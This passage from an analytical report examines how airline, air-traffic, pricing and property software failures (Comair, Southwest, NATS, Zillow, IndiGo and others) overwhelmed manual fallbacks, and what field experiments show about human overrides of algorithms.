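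Software needs a record of an override to learn correctly from it. Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, points out that when a person replaces a recommended price, the algorithm may credit the resulting booking to its own recommendation. Miroshnichenko proposes recording both the recommended price and the price the customer saw. On the example flight, software that recorded only its own recommendation would link 50 high-fare sales to a protection level of zero, which would be misleading evidence that leaving the cheap fare open does no harm.

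## Investigations of systems that stopped and left people with too much to do by hand

When a schedule breaks down, staff have to rebuild it one crew and one aircraft at a time. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from investigations of a few very bad days, when the operators' manual fallback was far too small for the job.

### Comair, December 2004

Comair was a regional airline owned by Delta, with 1,145 flights a day and a hub at Cincinnati. It used a program called TRACK, which it had leased from SBS International since 1986, to assign 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants to flights. TRACK also checked each assignment against union contracts and the federal rules on flying time and rest.

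The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (2005) begins with a storm on December 22. Ice and snow froze aircraft to the ground at Cincinnati, and on the second morning workers needed 8 to 12 hours to dig out each one. Many crew members who lived nearby couldn't get to the airport because the roads were closed. Comair flew 56% of its schedule on the first day, 17% on the second and 39% on the third. Over those three days, its staff entered about 6,200 crew changes into TRACK, or more than 2,000 a day. In an average month, TRACK handles about 850 transactions of all kinds a day.

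Neither Comair nor SBS knew that TRACK had a fixed limit of 32,000 transactions a month. From January to November, the airline had averaged 25,800 a month and never exceeded 30,000. At about 10 p.m. on December 24, as Comair was beginning to recover from the storm, the count reached 32,000 and TRACK shut down.

Comair kept a copy of its most important crew data outside TRACK so that schedulers could work on paper. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2007), they crewed seven flights this way on the night of the shutdown. The Office of Inspector General instead attributes the seven flights to a four-hour power cut in January 2004, when the paper system worked as intended. Either way, the paper system is known to have crewed only seven flights, and Comair had 1,100 to crew on December 25. Early that day, managers concluded that paper could support only a small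 number of flights and cancelled all 1,100.

Removing the limit would have taken weeks of reprogramming. Comair and SBS instead restored TRACK to its state on December 21 and added back only the flights that had flown since then. Leaving out the cancelled flights brought the month's count down to about 25,800, and TRACK was running again by about 10 p.m. on December 25. But by then crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. Comair cancelled or delayed about 2,800 of the roughly 3,400 flights scheduled for the next three days. It returned to a full schedule on December 29.

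Comair later argued that it could not have foreseen a hidden defect in another company's code. The U.S. Department of Transportation rejected this argument in a dispute over hotel vouchers for stranded passengers. It reasoned that Comair only needed to know that TRACK might fail, not how, and that an airline with a written backup procedure clearly knew that. The procedure had been adequate for a four-hour power cut on an otherwise manageable day, but it was far too limited for an outage that began with thousands of crew assignments already out of order.

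### Southwest, December 2022

Southwest's crew software didn't shut down. It kept producing solutions, but the schedule changed faster than the software could repair it.

Winter Storm Elliott triggered the failure when it hit Southwest's operations in Denver and Chicago from December 21. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is Senate committee testimony by Casey Murray, then president of the Southwest pilots' union, so it presents one side of a dispute, although it includes internal messages and crew data.

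Southwest used two programs to recover from disruptions. Dispatchers used one, known as the Baker, to decide which flights to delay or cancel. It rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The second, SkySolver, then looked for new assignments for pilots and flight attendants. On December 22, Southwest cancelled many flights shortly before departure, after schedulers had already built a plan for the following day, so they had to start again. SkySolver often produced its answer too late, after the situation had changed.

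Schedulers then had to do the work by hand. The crew lists had become unreliable, so they had to locate crew members, largely by telephone. Crews waited on hold for hours, and many had no hotel room because stranded passengers needed rooms too. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point. Those pilots then needed rest, so the slow repairs to the schedule left more flights without a crew.

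Southwest had pilots available but could not match them to flights. Between 1,000 and 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to wherever the airline wanted them next. On December 26, Southwest cut its schedule by more than half through December 29 to give itself time to reset. Murray says this made matters worse at first. Southwest cancelled flights that its records showed as having no crew, but nearly all of those flights had a captain and a first officer, whose later flights then lost their pilots. The airline flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position.

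The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and over two million stranded passengers. The union counted 16,700 cancelled flights. Southwest put its losses at more than $1.1 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

The parties broadly agree on this sequence but disagree about the cause. The union blames management. It says it had warned about the crew scheduling technology since 2014, and that thunderstorms in Florida caused a smaller collapse of the same kind in October 2021, with over 2,200 cancellations. It also points out that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, and concludes that the fault lay in Southwest's outdated procedures and patchwork of systems.

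Southwest's executives gave different explanations. On December 26 Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, told employees that aircraft were available but that the company's technology couldn't match crews to them. The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* (2023) reports that at the Senate hearing in February, Watterson first named a shortage of de-icing equipment and other winter infrastructure, then said the software had compounded the problem. A week before the hearing, the chief executive, Bob Jordan, had called the disruption a weather event that grew until it overwhelmed the technology, and denied that technology was the cause.

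The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for late refunds, missing flight notifications and an overwhelmed call centre. To get quick relief for passengers, it also closed an investigation into whether Southwest had published an unrealistic schedule, without making a finding. Southwest accepted the penalty but not the findings, according to ch-aviation, an airline news service.

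The union's comparison with other airlines is good evidence that SkySolver alone did not cause the collapse. It doesn't prove that the software was adequate, because the other airlines may have given it far fewer late cancellations to solve. A fair comparison would need the number of late changes per hour at each airline. If SkySolver could handle late changes only up to a certain rate, both explanations could be partly right, since poor winter preparation could have pushed the rate above that limit and left the software unable to bring it back down.

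### UK air traffic control, August 2023

NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying over the United Kingdom, lost automatic processing of flight plans on August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year. Airlines file a plan for every flight, and a program called FPRSA-R extracts the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. An independent panel wrote the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), and NATS published its own investigation.

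At 08:32 FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A plan lists the points along the route by short codes, and more than 3,000 points worldwide share a code with another point. This route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, both coded DVL. The airline's original plan listed only Devil's Lake. European flight planning software had added Deauville and other points before sending the plan to NATS.

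FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It accepted an exit point only if the point's code also appeared in the airline's original plan. The codes for the first two candidates did not. The third candidate was Deauville, whose code, DVL, was in the plan but referred to Devil's Lake there. This put the exit from UK airspace much earlier in the route than the entry. FPRSA-R treated this as corrupt data and made a fail-safe halt to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over with the same software, received the same plan and halted too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

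Staff at the control centre in Swanwick could still type plans in by hand, using seven terminals intended for correcting the few plans that the software rejected each day. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, while FPRSA-R normally handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times and about 900 at peak. The next system in the chain always held data for the coming four hours of flights, which gave staff a reserve.

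The reserve was usable for less than four hours, because stored plans go out of date as flights change their speed, route or departure time. Staff had to enter those changes by hand, giving priority to aircraft already in the air, and the number of corrections grew as the data aged. NATS told the panel that manual entry could keep up for only about two hours, however much data was stored. The NATS investigation found that some employees hadn't understood this and had expected to need flight restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

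NATS restricted traffic in steps:

| Time | Maximum flights per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | No limit; automatic processing stops |
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to lift the limits |
| 18:03 | No limit |

The lowest limit was half the number of flight plans that staff could enter per hour, because they spent much of their time updating flights already in the system. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so aircraft already flying and those leaving from places such as the United States could still come. NATS staff exempted 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely, and the panel found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

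The search for the fault took most of the morning because the bad plan kept coming back. A separate message system delivered the plans to FPRSA-R and removed each one from its queue only after FPRSA-R had confirmed receipt. FPRSA-R halted before confirming this one, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue and halted FPRSA-R again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineers had set up a pause that held back only new messages, but they believed it held back every message, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault in FPRSA-R itself.

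The engineers followed their escalation procedure one level at a time. A specialist on call at home first tried to help remotely, then had to drive to Swanwick for a full restart and arrived at 11:47. Restarting the hardware did not help. At 12:39, more than four hours after the halt, a more senior engineer called Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems. By 12:58 its staff had told NATS how to isolate the plan, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

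At 10:43, over two hours after the halt, NATS first told Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, that restrictions were needed. Some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. By 12:45 Gatwick was asking airlines to cancel 80% of their flights, and Heathrow was asking them to cancel all flights to UK, Irish and other European airports until 18:00. These requests made sense when nobody knew how long the repair would take, but the airlines couldn't easily reverse the cancellations. At 20:30, with all restrictions lifted, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

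A week later, NATS (2023) estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500 flights on the day and operated 5,500. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that cancellations and delays affected over 700,000 passengers. The last rerouted passengers completed their journeys the following weekend.

### Delta, July 2024

Delta's crew tracking failed after an outage unrelated to scheduling. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and airline staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta said that one of its crew tracking tools could not process the number of changes the shutdown caused, so the airline struggled to match crews with flights even as its computers came back. It later told investors it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other large US airlines recovered sooner, which CrowdStrike and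 Microsoft cited to argue that Delta's own systems were to blame for the length of the disruption. The Southwest pilots' union had made a similar comparison between its airline and other SkySolver users. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued the company.

### Why a backlog may never clear

Simple arithmetic explains how a fallback that copes on an ordinary day can fail for several days after a storm. Count the crew assignments that are waiting for somebody to repair them. Each hour,

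change in backlog = new repairs needed − repairs completed.

Suppose an airline has to repair its crew schedules by hand, and an ordinary day requires 90 repairs an hour. A storm raises that to 200 an hour for ten hours, after which it returns to 90. The recovery time depends on how many repairs the staff can make an hour.

| Repairs completed per hour | Backlog when the storm ends | Time to clear it |
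|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,100 | Never |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 120 | 800 | 27 hours |
| 150 | 500 | 8 hours |

A team that can make exactly 90 repairs an hour can keep up with an ordinary day's work, but it never clears the 1,100 leftover repairs, because only capacity above the ordinary workload reduces the backlog. Raising capacity from 100 repairs an hour to 120 triples the spare capacity, from 10 an hour to 30. It also leaves a smaller backlog to clear, so recovery takes about a quarter of the time.

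The table is too optimistic if waiting repairs cause new ones, as they did at Southwest when crews ran out of working time. Suppose each waiting repair causes an average of 0.02 new ones an hour, or one every 50 hours. Then

change in backlog = ordinary new repairs + 0.02 × backlog − repairs completed.

If 90 ordinary repairs come in each hour and the team can complete 100, a backlog of 500 stays constant. The team can clear a smaller backlog, but a larger one grows even in perfect weather. If 1,000 repairs are waiting when the storm ends, about 1,300 will be waiting a day later, and the total will rise faster every hour. In general, the tipping point is the team's hourly spare capacity divided by the number of new repairs that each waiting repair causes per hour.

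The airline can rarely find more trained schedulers on the same day, but it can reduce the number of new repairs by cancelling flights. If it cancels half its schedule and the ordinary workload falls from 90 to 45 repairs an hour, the team in the example can clear all 1,000 repairs in about 23 hours. Comair cancelled a whole day of flights, Southwest cut more than half its schedule, and NATS used hourly limits to reduce the number of new flight plans. These decisions caused a large share of the cancellations, but they were probably necessary by the time managers made them. An earlier, smaller cut might have kept the backlog below the tipping point.

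Cancelling a flight adds schedule repairs at first, because it leaves a crew and an aircraft somewhere other than where the schedule needs them next. The example assumes it creates no work. It adds even more repairs when dispatchers choose which flights to cancel without knowing where the crews are. The union criticized Southwest's December 26 decision on these grounds.

### Recovery after the fault is gone

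An operation takes much longer to recover than its software, because aircraft still have to be moved after the program is fixed. A recent example is the FAA's nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026, which the agency blamed on a telecommunications failure and not on SMART.

The stop lasted less than five hours. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, reports 9,201 cancelled flights on that Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 on Sunday as of that evening. Nearly half of the roughly 17,850 cancellations came after the day of the stop.

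| Event | Length of the fault | What came after |
|---|---|---|
| Comair, 2004 | About 24 hours | Three more days of heavy cancellations and delays |
| NATS, 2023 | About 6 hours | Some passengers stranded until the following weekend |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Under 5 hours | About 8,650 more cancellations over two days |

Many aircraft fly from city to city through the day, so a five-hour stop leaves them scattered along their routes, away from the airports where their first flights of the next day begin. Javier Vidal, whose company sells software for coordinating ground staff, told Lin that refueling, cleaning and loading add another delay. Airlines usually assign these tasks by scheduled arrival time. When one aircraft lands late and another early, the same worker is due at both, and during a large disruption, staff may not know which tasks their colleagues have finished. Vidal has a product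 to sell, but his description fits the crew problems at Southwest, where staff short of time also had to search for information because records were out of date.

The length of a software outage is a poor guide to how much manual work an operator should plan for. Comair's schedulers managed a four-hour outage in January 2004 because crews and aircraft were still mostly where they were scheduled to be. The December outage lasted six times as long, but it mattered more that the storm had already scattered the crews.

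### Why the causes are clearer than the frequency

Investigators can firmly establish how a system failed, partly because a successful repair also tests their explanation. TRACK ran again once Comair had brought the transaction count back below 32,000, and FPRSA-R ran again once engineers had removed one flight plan from the queue. Either result would be hard to explain if the investigators had identified the wrong fault.

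Investigators can also rerun the failure, and sometimes this changes the explanation. The first version of the UK panel's final report, in May 2024, said that the manufacturer had left out logic that NATS had specified, which would have kept the program from confusing the two points. In June, NATS tested the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R and found that it lacked the same logic but contained a different check. With that check, staff would have had to handle only the Paris plan by hand that morning, instead of every plan. Neither NATS nor the panel had previously known that the check existed. The manufacturer had dropped it when rewriting the program in 2021, as the Civil Aviation Authority explains in an addendum of July 2024.

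Investigators have more trouble determining how much each cause contributed. Comair cancelled or delayed 91% of its flights in the three days before TRACK failed, and the temperature in Cincinnati stayed below freezing into December 25. Some of that day's 1,100 flights would surely have been cancelled even if TRACK had worked, but nobody can say how many. The Office of Inspector General also relied heavily on figures from the airlines and did not check how reliable those figures were. At Southwest, the bad weather, the equipment shortage, the procedures and the software affected the same flights in the same week, and the people describing these causes had money or reputations at stake.

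Operators cannot use these investigations to estimate how often to expect such a failure, because each investigation began after a disaster. Governments rarely report on a scheduling system that stops for an hour and leaves staff to assign crews to a few dozen flights by hand. Comair's manual fallback worked during a power cut in January 2004, but this is on record only because the same fallback was overwhelmed eleven months later. Counting successes and failures in the published reports would therefore make manual fallbacks look less reliable than they are.

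A few sources do give wider counts. Seven other airlines used the same version of TRACK as Comair, and SBS said none of them was close to the limit because they flew less. The Southwest pilots' union counted one major operational failure at its airline every 18 months since 2011, though it chose which events to include. The NATS investigation shows that most engineering events at the company between January and October 2023 were planned work and that only two caused delays: the August halt and an unrelated network failure in June.

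NATS described the circumstances of the August halt as extremely rare, and said that FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering them. That figure makes the failure look rarer than it was. The addendum implies that a plan like the one for Paris would not have stopped the program before the 2021 rewrite, so only the roughly two years of plans since then are relevant. One halt in two years is weak evidence of the long-run rate. If such halts happen independently and at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one every four months to one every 80 years.

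## Case reports of systems that kept running on a wrong forecast or plan

Comair's schedulers and the staff at NATS knew almost immediately that their software had stopped. When software instead keeps buying, pricing or rostering on wrong numbers, people may not notice the mistake until a customer sees an absurd price, flights are left without crews or the company closes its books for the quarter.

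### Price robots

Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace use software that sets their prices by tracking competitors' prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of clearance pricing at the fashion chain Zara, mentions two notorious failures of unsupervised pricing, a textbook listed at $23 million and thousands of products on sale for a penny. In both cases the sellers could have changed their prices at any time but weren't monitoring them.

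In April 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology, and found two new ones on Amazon, each priced at more than a million dollars. Eisen followed the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to undercut it. The second seller's software then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

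A full round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. Together they raised the price by 27% a day, and the more expensive copy went from $2.2 million on April 8 to $23.7 million on April 18. The next day, the first seller cut its price to about $106. At 27% a day, a price takes 52 days to rise from $106 to $23.7 million, so the two programs had probably been raising each other's prices for weeks before anyone noticed. The mistake cost the sellers very little, since probably nobody bought a copy at those prices.

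On the evening of December 12, 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that adjusted prices for Amazon sellers, cut the price of thousands of products to £0.01 for about an hour. Shoppers noticed quickly and bought in bulk. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already dispatched some of the goods. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, citing a newspaper report from that month, give losses of up to £100,000 for many small vendors.

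The error that lasted longer therefore cost far less. The total loss depends on how many wrong decisions take effect before somebody steps in and how much each one costs. An underpriced toy can sell out in minutes, whereas an overpriced book sells no copies however long it stays on the website.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, which runs a large US property website, started a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes, made light repairs and resold them a few months later. Each offer depended on a forecast of the resale price. Software made the forecast, and from February 2021 Zillow used its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as the opening cash offer on many homes. The company also employed pricing experts, who could in principle correct an offer before Zillow was committed to it.

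In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 per home bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably because it had already signed the contracts. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

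Zillow's accounts show that its homes business lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021 and $422 million in the third quarter alone. Such a loss can stay hidden partly because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half the software's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers, and the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers pick out the overestimates.

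Rising house prices can hide overpayment. If a company overpays by $20,000 per home and homes gain $25,000 between purchase and resale, it still makes $5,000 on each, ignoring repairs and fees. If the gain shrinks to $5,000, it loses $15,000 on each home, including those it bought before the market slowed. US house prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021, so Zillow could have been overpaying for some time before its results showed it.

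When Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October, it first cited a backlog of renovations and limited operating capacity, not its forecasts, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Two weeks later, the chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Limited capacity did contribute somewhat, because a company that can't repair and sell its homes quickly has to forecast prices further ahead.

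Former employees gave the press a different account that November, saying that Zillow had been losing homes to competitors because its offers were too low, that executives pushed to buy more, and that the company discouraged or prevented its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's offers. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also added money to the algorithm's prices. If these accounts are right, managers could raise the software's offers but staff who thought them too high could not lower them, and it would be misleading to blame only the forecast.

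The two accounts are compatible. Zillow's competitor Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow that quarter without a write-down of similar size, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the housing market cooled, so Barton was right about the risk. It is unknown whether the pricing experts would have avoided the loss. Finding out would require comparing the prices they wanted to offer with what the homes eventually sold for.

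### American Airlines

A wrong plan does less damage if it is discovered before anyone has to carry it out. American Airlines' pilots can drop and swap trips through a scheduling program, which should approve a request only if enough other pilots remain to cover the flight. In November 2017 the program approved far too many requests for time off over the holidays. The pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, said that more than 15,000 flights between December 17 and 31 lacked a captain, a first officer or both.

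American disputed the scale of the problem. It offered pilots one and a half times their normal pay to fly the open trips, called on its reserve pilots, and soon said that only a few hundred flights still lacked a full crew. Its figure differed from the union's partly because the union counted the trips pilots had dropped, while the airline counted those still open after it had started to fill them. The union objected that the airline had set the higher pay rate without negotiating, and the two sides then reached an agreement. No wave of cancellations followed, and the main known cost was the extra pay.

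The airline learned of the error about three weeks before the first affected departures, which gave it time to find crews. The same number of gaps on the day of departure would have been disastrous. There were other safeguards against a repeat besides the software, but the software failed in a similar way in July 2022. Pilots were able to drop trips on more than 12,000 flights, according to the union, and American again paid extra to fill them.

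### IndiGo

IndiGo, which carries about two-thirds of India's domestic air passengers, had nearly two years to prepare for the pilot rules that disrupted its schedule. India announced the rules, which required longer rest periods and fewer night landings, in January 2024, and the second phase took effect on November 1, 2025. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, civil aviation minister Naidu (2025) told parliament that IndiGo had promised full compliance and had confirmed it was ready for its winter schedule.

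IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November and attributed 755 of them to crew shortages under the new rules, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo disruptions* (2025). This early sign of trouble was easy to overlook because, at about 2,300 flights a day, the cancellations made up less than 2% of the month's schedule. Punctuality was a clearer warning. On-time performance at six large airports fell from 84.1% in October to 69% in November, according to Outlook Business' *Why IndiGo Began Losing Market Share Even before December Crisis*.

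Deccan Herald, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, traces the collapse to the evening of December 2, when a fault in the check-in system delayed late-night flights. The delays disrupted a pilot roster that IndiGo had only recently adapted to the new rules. The regulator counted 2,507 cancelled IndiGo flights and 1,852 delayed ones between December 3 and 5. On December 5, the airline flew only 706 flights. The government suspended the new rules for IndiGo, capped fares and added trains.

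A roster within the legal limits can still collapse like this, because the law caps how long a crew may work but doesn't require the airline to plan for delays. Suppose an airline has 800 crew shifts a day and 20 spare crews. On a normal day, delays push 2% of the shifts over the limit, and the spare crews can cover all 16. If a computer fault raises the share to 6%, 48 crews need replacing and 28 shifts are left uncovered. Shakti Lumba, IndiGo's first head of operations, told Deccan Herald that one cancellation at the airline would affect at least six flights. At that rate, one cancellation for each uncovered shift would affect at least 168 flights.

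India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), set up a four-member inquiry. The inquiry's full report is confidential, according to *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* (Patel), but the regulator published its main findings in January. *DGCA imposes Rs 22.20 cr penalty on IndiGo* (Mishra, 2026) lists four primary causes: over-optimised operations, poor preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in system software, and failings in management structure and operational control. According to the regulator, quoted in *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), IndiGo had designed its rosters to run at the limits of permissible duty periods, with little margin for recovery. It also relied heavily on flying crews as passengers to their next assignment and on swapping aircraft between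 flights. Both practices make each crew's day depend on more aircraft being on time.

The regulator hasn't said how much each cause contributed, which program was deficient or how that program failed. Its sanctions suggest that it mainly blames management. It cautioned the chief executive, warned several other managers, and ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from current duties. It also made IndiGo pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, to be released as the airline completes reforms in four areas, only one of which concerns digital systems. The state broadcaster's summary, News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026), does not list software among the causes.

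On this evidence, managers were mainly responsible for the flawed plan, since they decide how much slack the scheduling software must keep. Weak software may then have slowed the repair, as it did at Southwest, but the published findings don't establish this. They also don't suggest that anyone at IndiGo lacked permission to change the roster.

IndiGo's explanation has changed over time. On December 3, in a statement attached to InterGlobe Aviation's *Clarification on news item appearing in moneycontrol.com dated December 04, 2025* (2025), the airline blamed minor technology faults, the winter schedule, weather, congestion and the new rules, and said it could not have anticipated their combined effect. A day later, it admitted to the DGCA that it had underestimated how many crew members the rules required, as News On AIR's *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions* (2025) reports.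 In 2026, it described the disruption as a one-off with "partially unforeseen" causes and said the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, according to the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). That is a generous reading of the DGCA's findings, which put poor planning first among the causes.

Pilots' representatives denied that there was a serious shortage. C.S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, told The Core's *IndiGo Crisis* that IndiGo lacked at most 60 to 70 captains, which would explain five or ten cancellations but not thousands. He blamed the winter schedule, which added about 150 flights, and new software the airline was introducing to get more work out of its crews and aircraft. An internal government document, which the journalist Tripathi describes, seems to support this view. It lists 4,575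 pilots in November, 891 more than the 3,684 that IndiGo's 307 Airbus aircraft needed by an international benchmark.

That surplus depends on the benchmark, which allows 12 pilots per aircraft regardless of how many hours the aircraft flies or how much rest the pilots must have. In January, IndiGo told the regulator that it needed 4,330 pilots under the new rules (2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers), which would reduce the November surplus to 245. The surplus could disappear if the January figure was for the schedule in force at the time, which the regulator had cut by 10%. The total also doesn't show whether enough of the pilots were captains, or whether pilots were available where and when they were needed.

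The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million, mostly for continuing to violate the new duty rules, as Mishra reports. The disruption cost the airline 5.77 billion rupees, or about $64 million, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Q3 Profit Falls 76%, December Flight Disruptions Cost ₹577 Cr*. Its chief executive, Pieter Elbers, later left. The airline may still have little slack. In the financial year that ended in March 2026, it added 18,000 flights but only 330 pilots, as Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports.

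### Demand forecasts in spring 2020

When the pandemic began, forecasting software was relying on past data that no longer applied. Shoppers emptied the shelves of flour and toilet paper, and air travel almost stopped. Few companies have published their forecast accuracy before and after, but Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, gave figures for a closely related prediction, whether a product will be on the shelf when the shopper gets there. The company told Fortune in 2020 that the accuracy of these predictions had dropped from 93% to 61%. Its engineers recovered much of the loss by training the model on a shorter and more recent stretch of data.

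To see the benefits and drawbacks of using a shorter history, suppose a shop normally sells 100 bags of flour a week, sales double for six weeks, and then return to normal.

| Forecast | Total shortfall during the boom | Total excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 12 weeks | 475 bags | 475 bags |
| Average of the last 3 weeks | 200 bags | 200 bags |

The three-week average does better in both directions. But in ordinary times a short average worsens the bullwhip effect, so a company that switches to one in a crisis has to decide when to switch back.

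A buyer who followed the news in March 2020 had information that the sales data didn't yet contain. Human buyers may still have forecast the following weeks poorly, since they had no experience of a pandemic either, and at Alibaba algorithms did better than buyers during a disruption.

### Why a wrong plan takes longer to find than a halt

| Case | What exposed the problem | How long it had lasted |
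|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans, 2023 | The software halted | Seconds |
| Penny prices, 2014 | Shoppers bought in bulk | Under an hour |
| IndiGo, 2025 | A check-in fault delayed flights | About a month |
| Textbook, 2011 | A biologist wanted a copy | Probably weeks |
| Zillow, 2021 | The company revalued its homes | Up to four months |

When a system halts, the starting time is obvious and the work that piles up forces people to respond, though they may still need hours to find the cause, as the engineers at NATS did. If the system keeps running on a wrong plan, people first have to discover that something is wrong. A check for broken rules would not have caught the textbook prices, because each price followed its rule exactly. It would also pass a roster that runs up to the legal duty limits with no margin for delays.

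Outcomes are also often slow to show whether a forecast or plan was right. Zillow could check a resale forecast only after it sold the house, and by then it had bought thousands more. Good results can also come from luck, such as a month without storms or a rising housing market. A company that questions a plan only after it loses money may be doing so when the plan is most expensive to change.

Running on a wrong plan can do less harm than halting. American's program produced thousands of bad approvals, but the airline had time to fix them, whereas the NATS halt disrupted flights the same day. The harm depends on how soon the decisions take effect and whether anyone can reverse them. It is easier to reassign a dropped trip three weeks before departure than to get out of a signed contract to buy a house.

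### Which failures become public

These cases all became public because the failures were conspicuous. Zillow had to inform its shareholders, IndiGo stranded passengers at airports across India, and the textbook's price was strange enough for people to talk about. If the two sellers' rules had settled on $180 instead of pushing the price ever higher, a few buyers would have overpaid or gone without, and Eisen would have had no reason to write about it. A completed spiral-down at an airline is similarly hard to notice because the forecasts look accurate.

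Successes are even less visible, because nobody opens an inquiry into software that reorders stock correctly for ten years or a manager who corrects a bad forecast within a day. Like the investigations of halts, these cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether software fails more often than people doing the same work.

Errors in one direction are also more likely to become public. Barton told investors that Zillow's forecasts had been wrong in both directions. When Zillow offered too much, it ended up with thousands of overpriced houses, and accounting rules required it to report the loss. When it offered too little, the owner sold to someone else, so Zillow had no loss to report.

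## Field experiments that took the override away

Unlike the case reports, a field experiment can show whether people or software do better in an ordinary month. The company lets staff override the software for some products or stores, blocks overrides for others, and compares the two groups over the same weeks. If both groups are large and randomly assigned, a clear difference in profit probably comes from the overrides.

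Researchers have made this comparison, or a similar one, for stock orders, shop ranges, prices and demand forecasts. These studies provide the best evidence for letting the software's decisions stand, evidence that the published accounts of Amazon's programme lack. In three of the four main studies, researchers also found products for which people improved the result.

### Stock orders at Alibaba

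Alibaba's buyers used to see the software's recommended orders and could ignore them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a new system in which the recommended order is final. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the company began with a test in April 2020 at its Freshippo supermarket chain in Shanghai. From August 2020 to November 2021, it had human buyers and algorithms compete on its Tmall Mart shopping site. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

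The algorithms ran out of stock less often than the buyers did and also held less stock. Larger orders prevent shortages but fill the warehouse, so improving both figures takes better forecasts or better timing. For goods with $10 million in daily sales, the researchers estimated the gain at $19 million a year (about 0.5% of sales) for a simpler algorithm and $31 million (about 0.8%) for a more advanced one.

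During China's local lockdowns, buyers panicked and placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that large orders take longer to arrive when every retailer wants more stock. In Xin's illustration, an order of twice the normal size might take 30% longer, and the supplier might deliver 20% less than the retailer ordered. If a shop has 1,000 units left, sells 100 a day, and can normally get 1,000 more in ten days, a normal order would arrive just as the stock ran out. With the 30% delay, an order for 2,000 would take 13 days, leaving the shop without stock for three.

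| | Normal order | Double order |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Delivery time | 10 days | 13 days |
| Units delivered | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Days without stock | 0 | 3 |
| Sales lost | 0 | 300 |

The buyer who doubles the order ends up with too much stock, has still lost 300 sales, and adds to the bullwhip effect.
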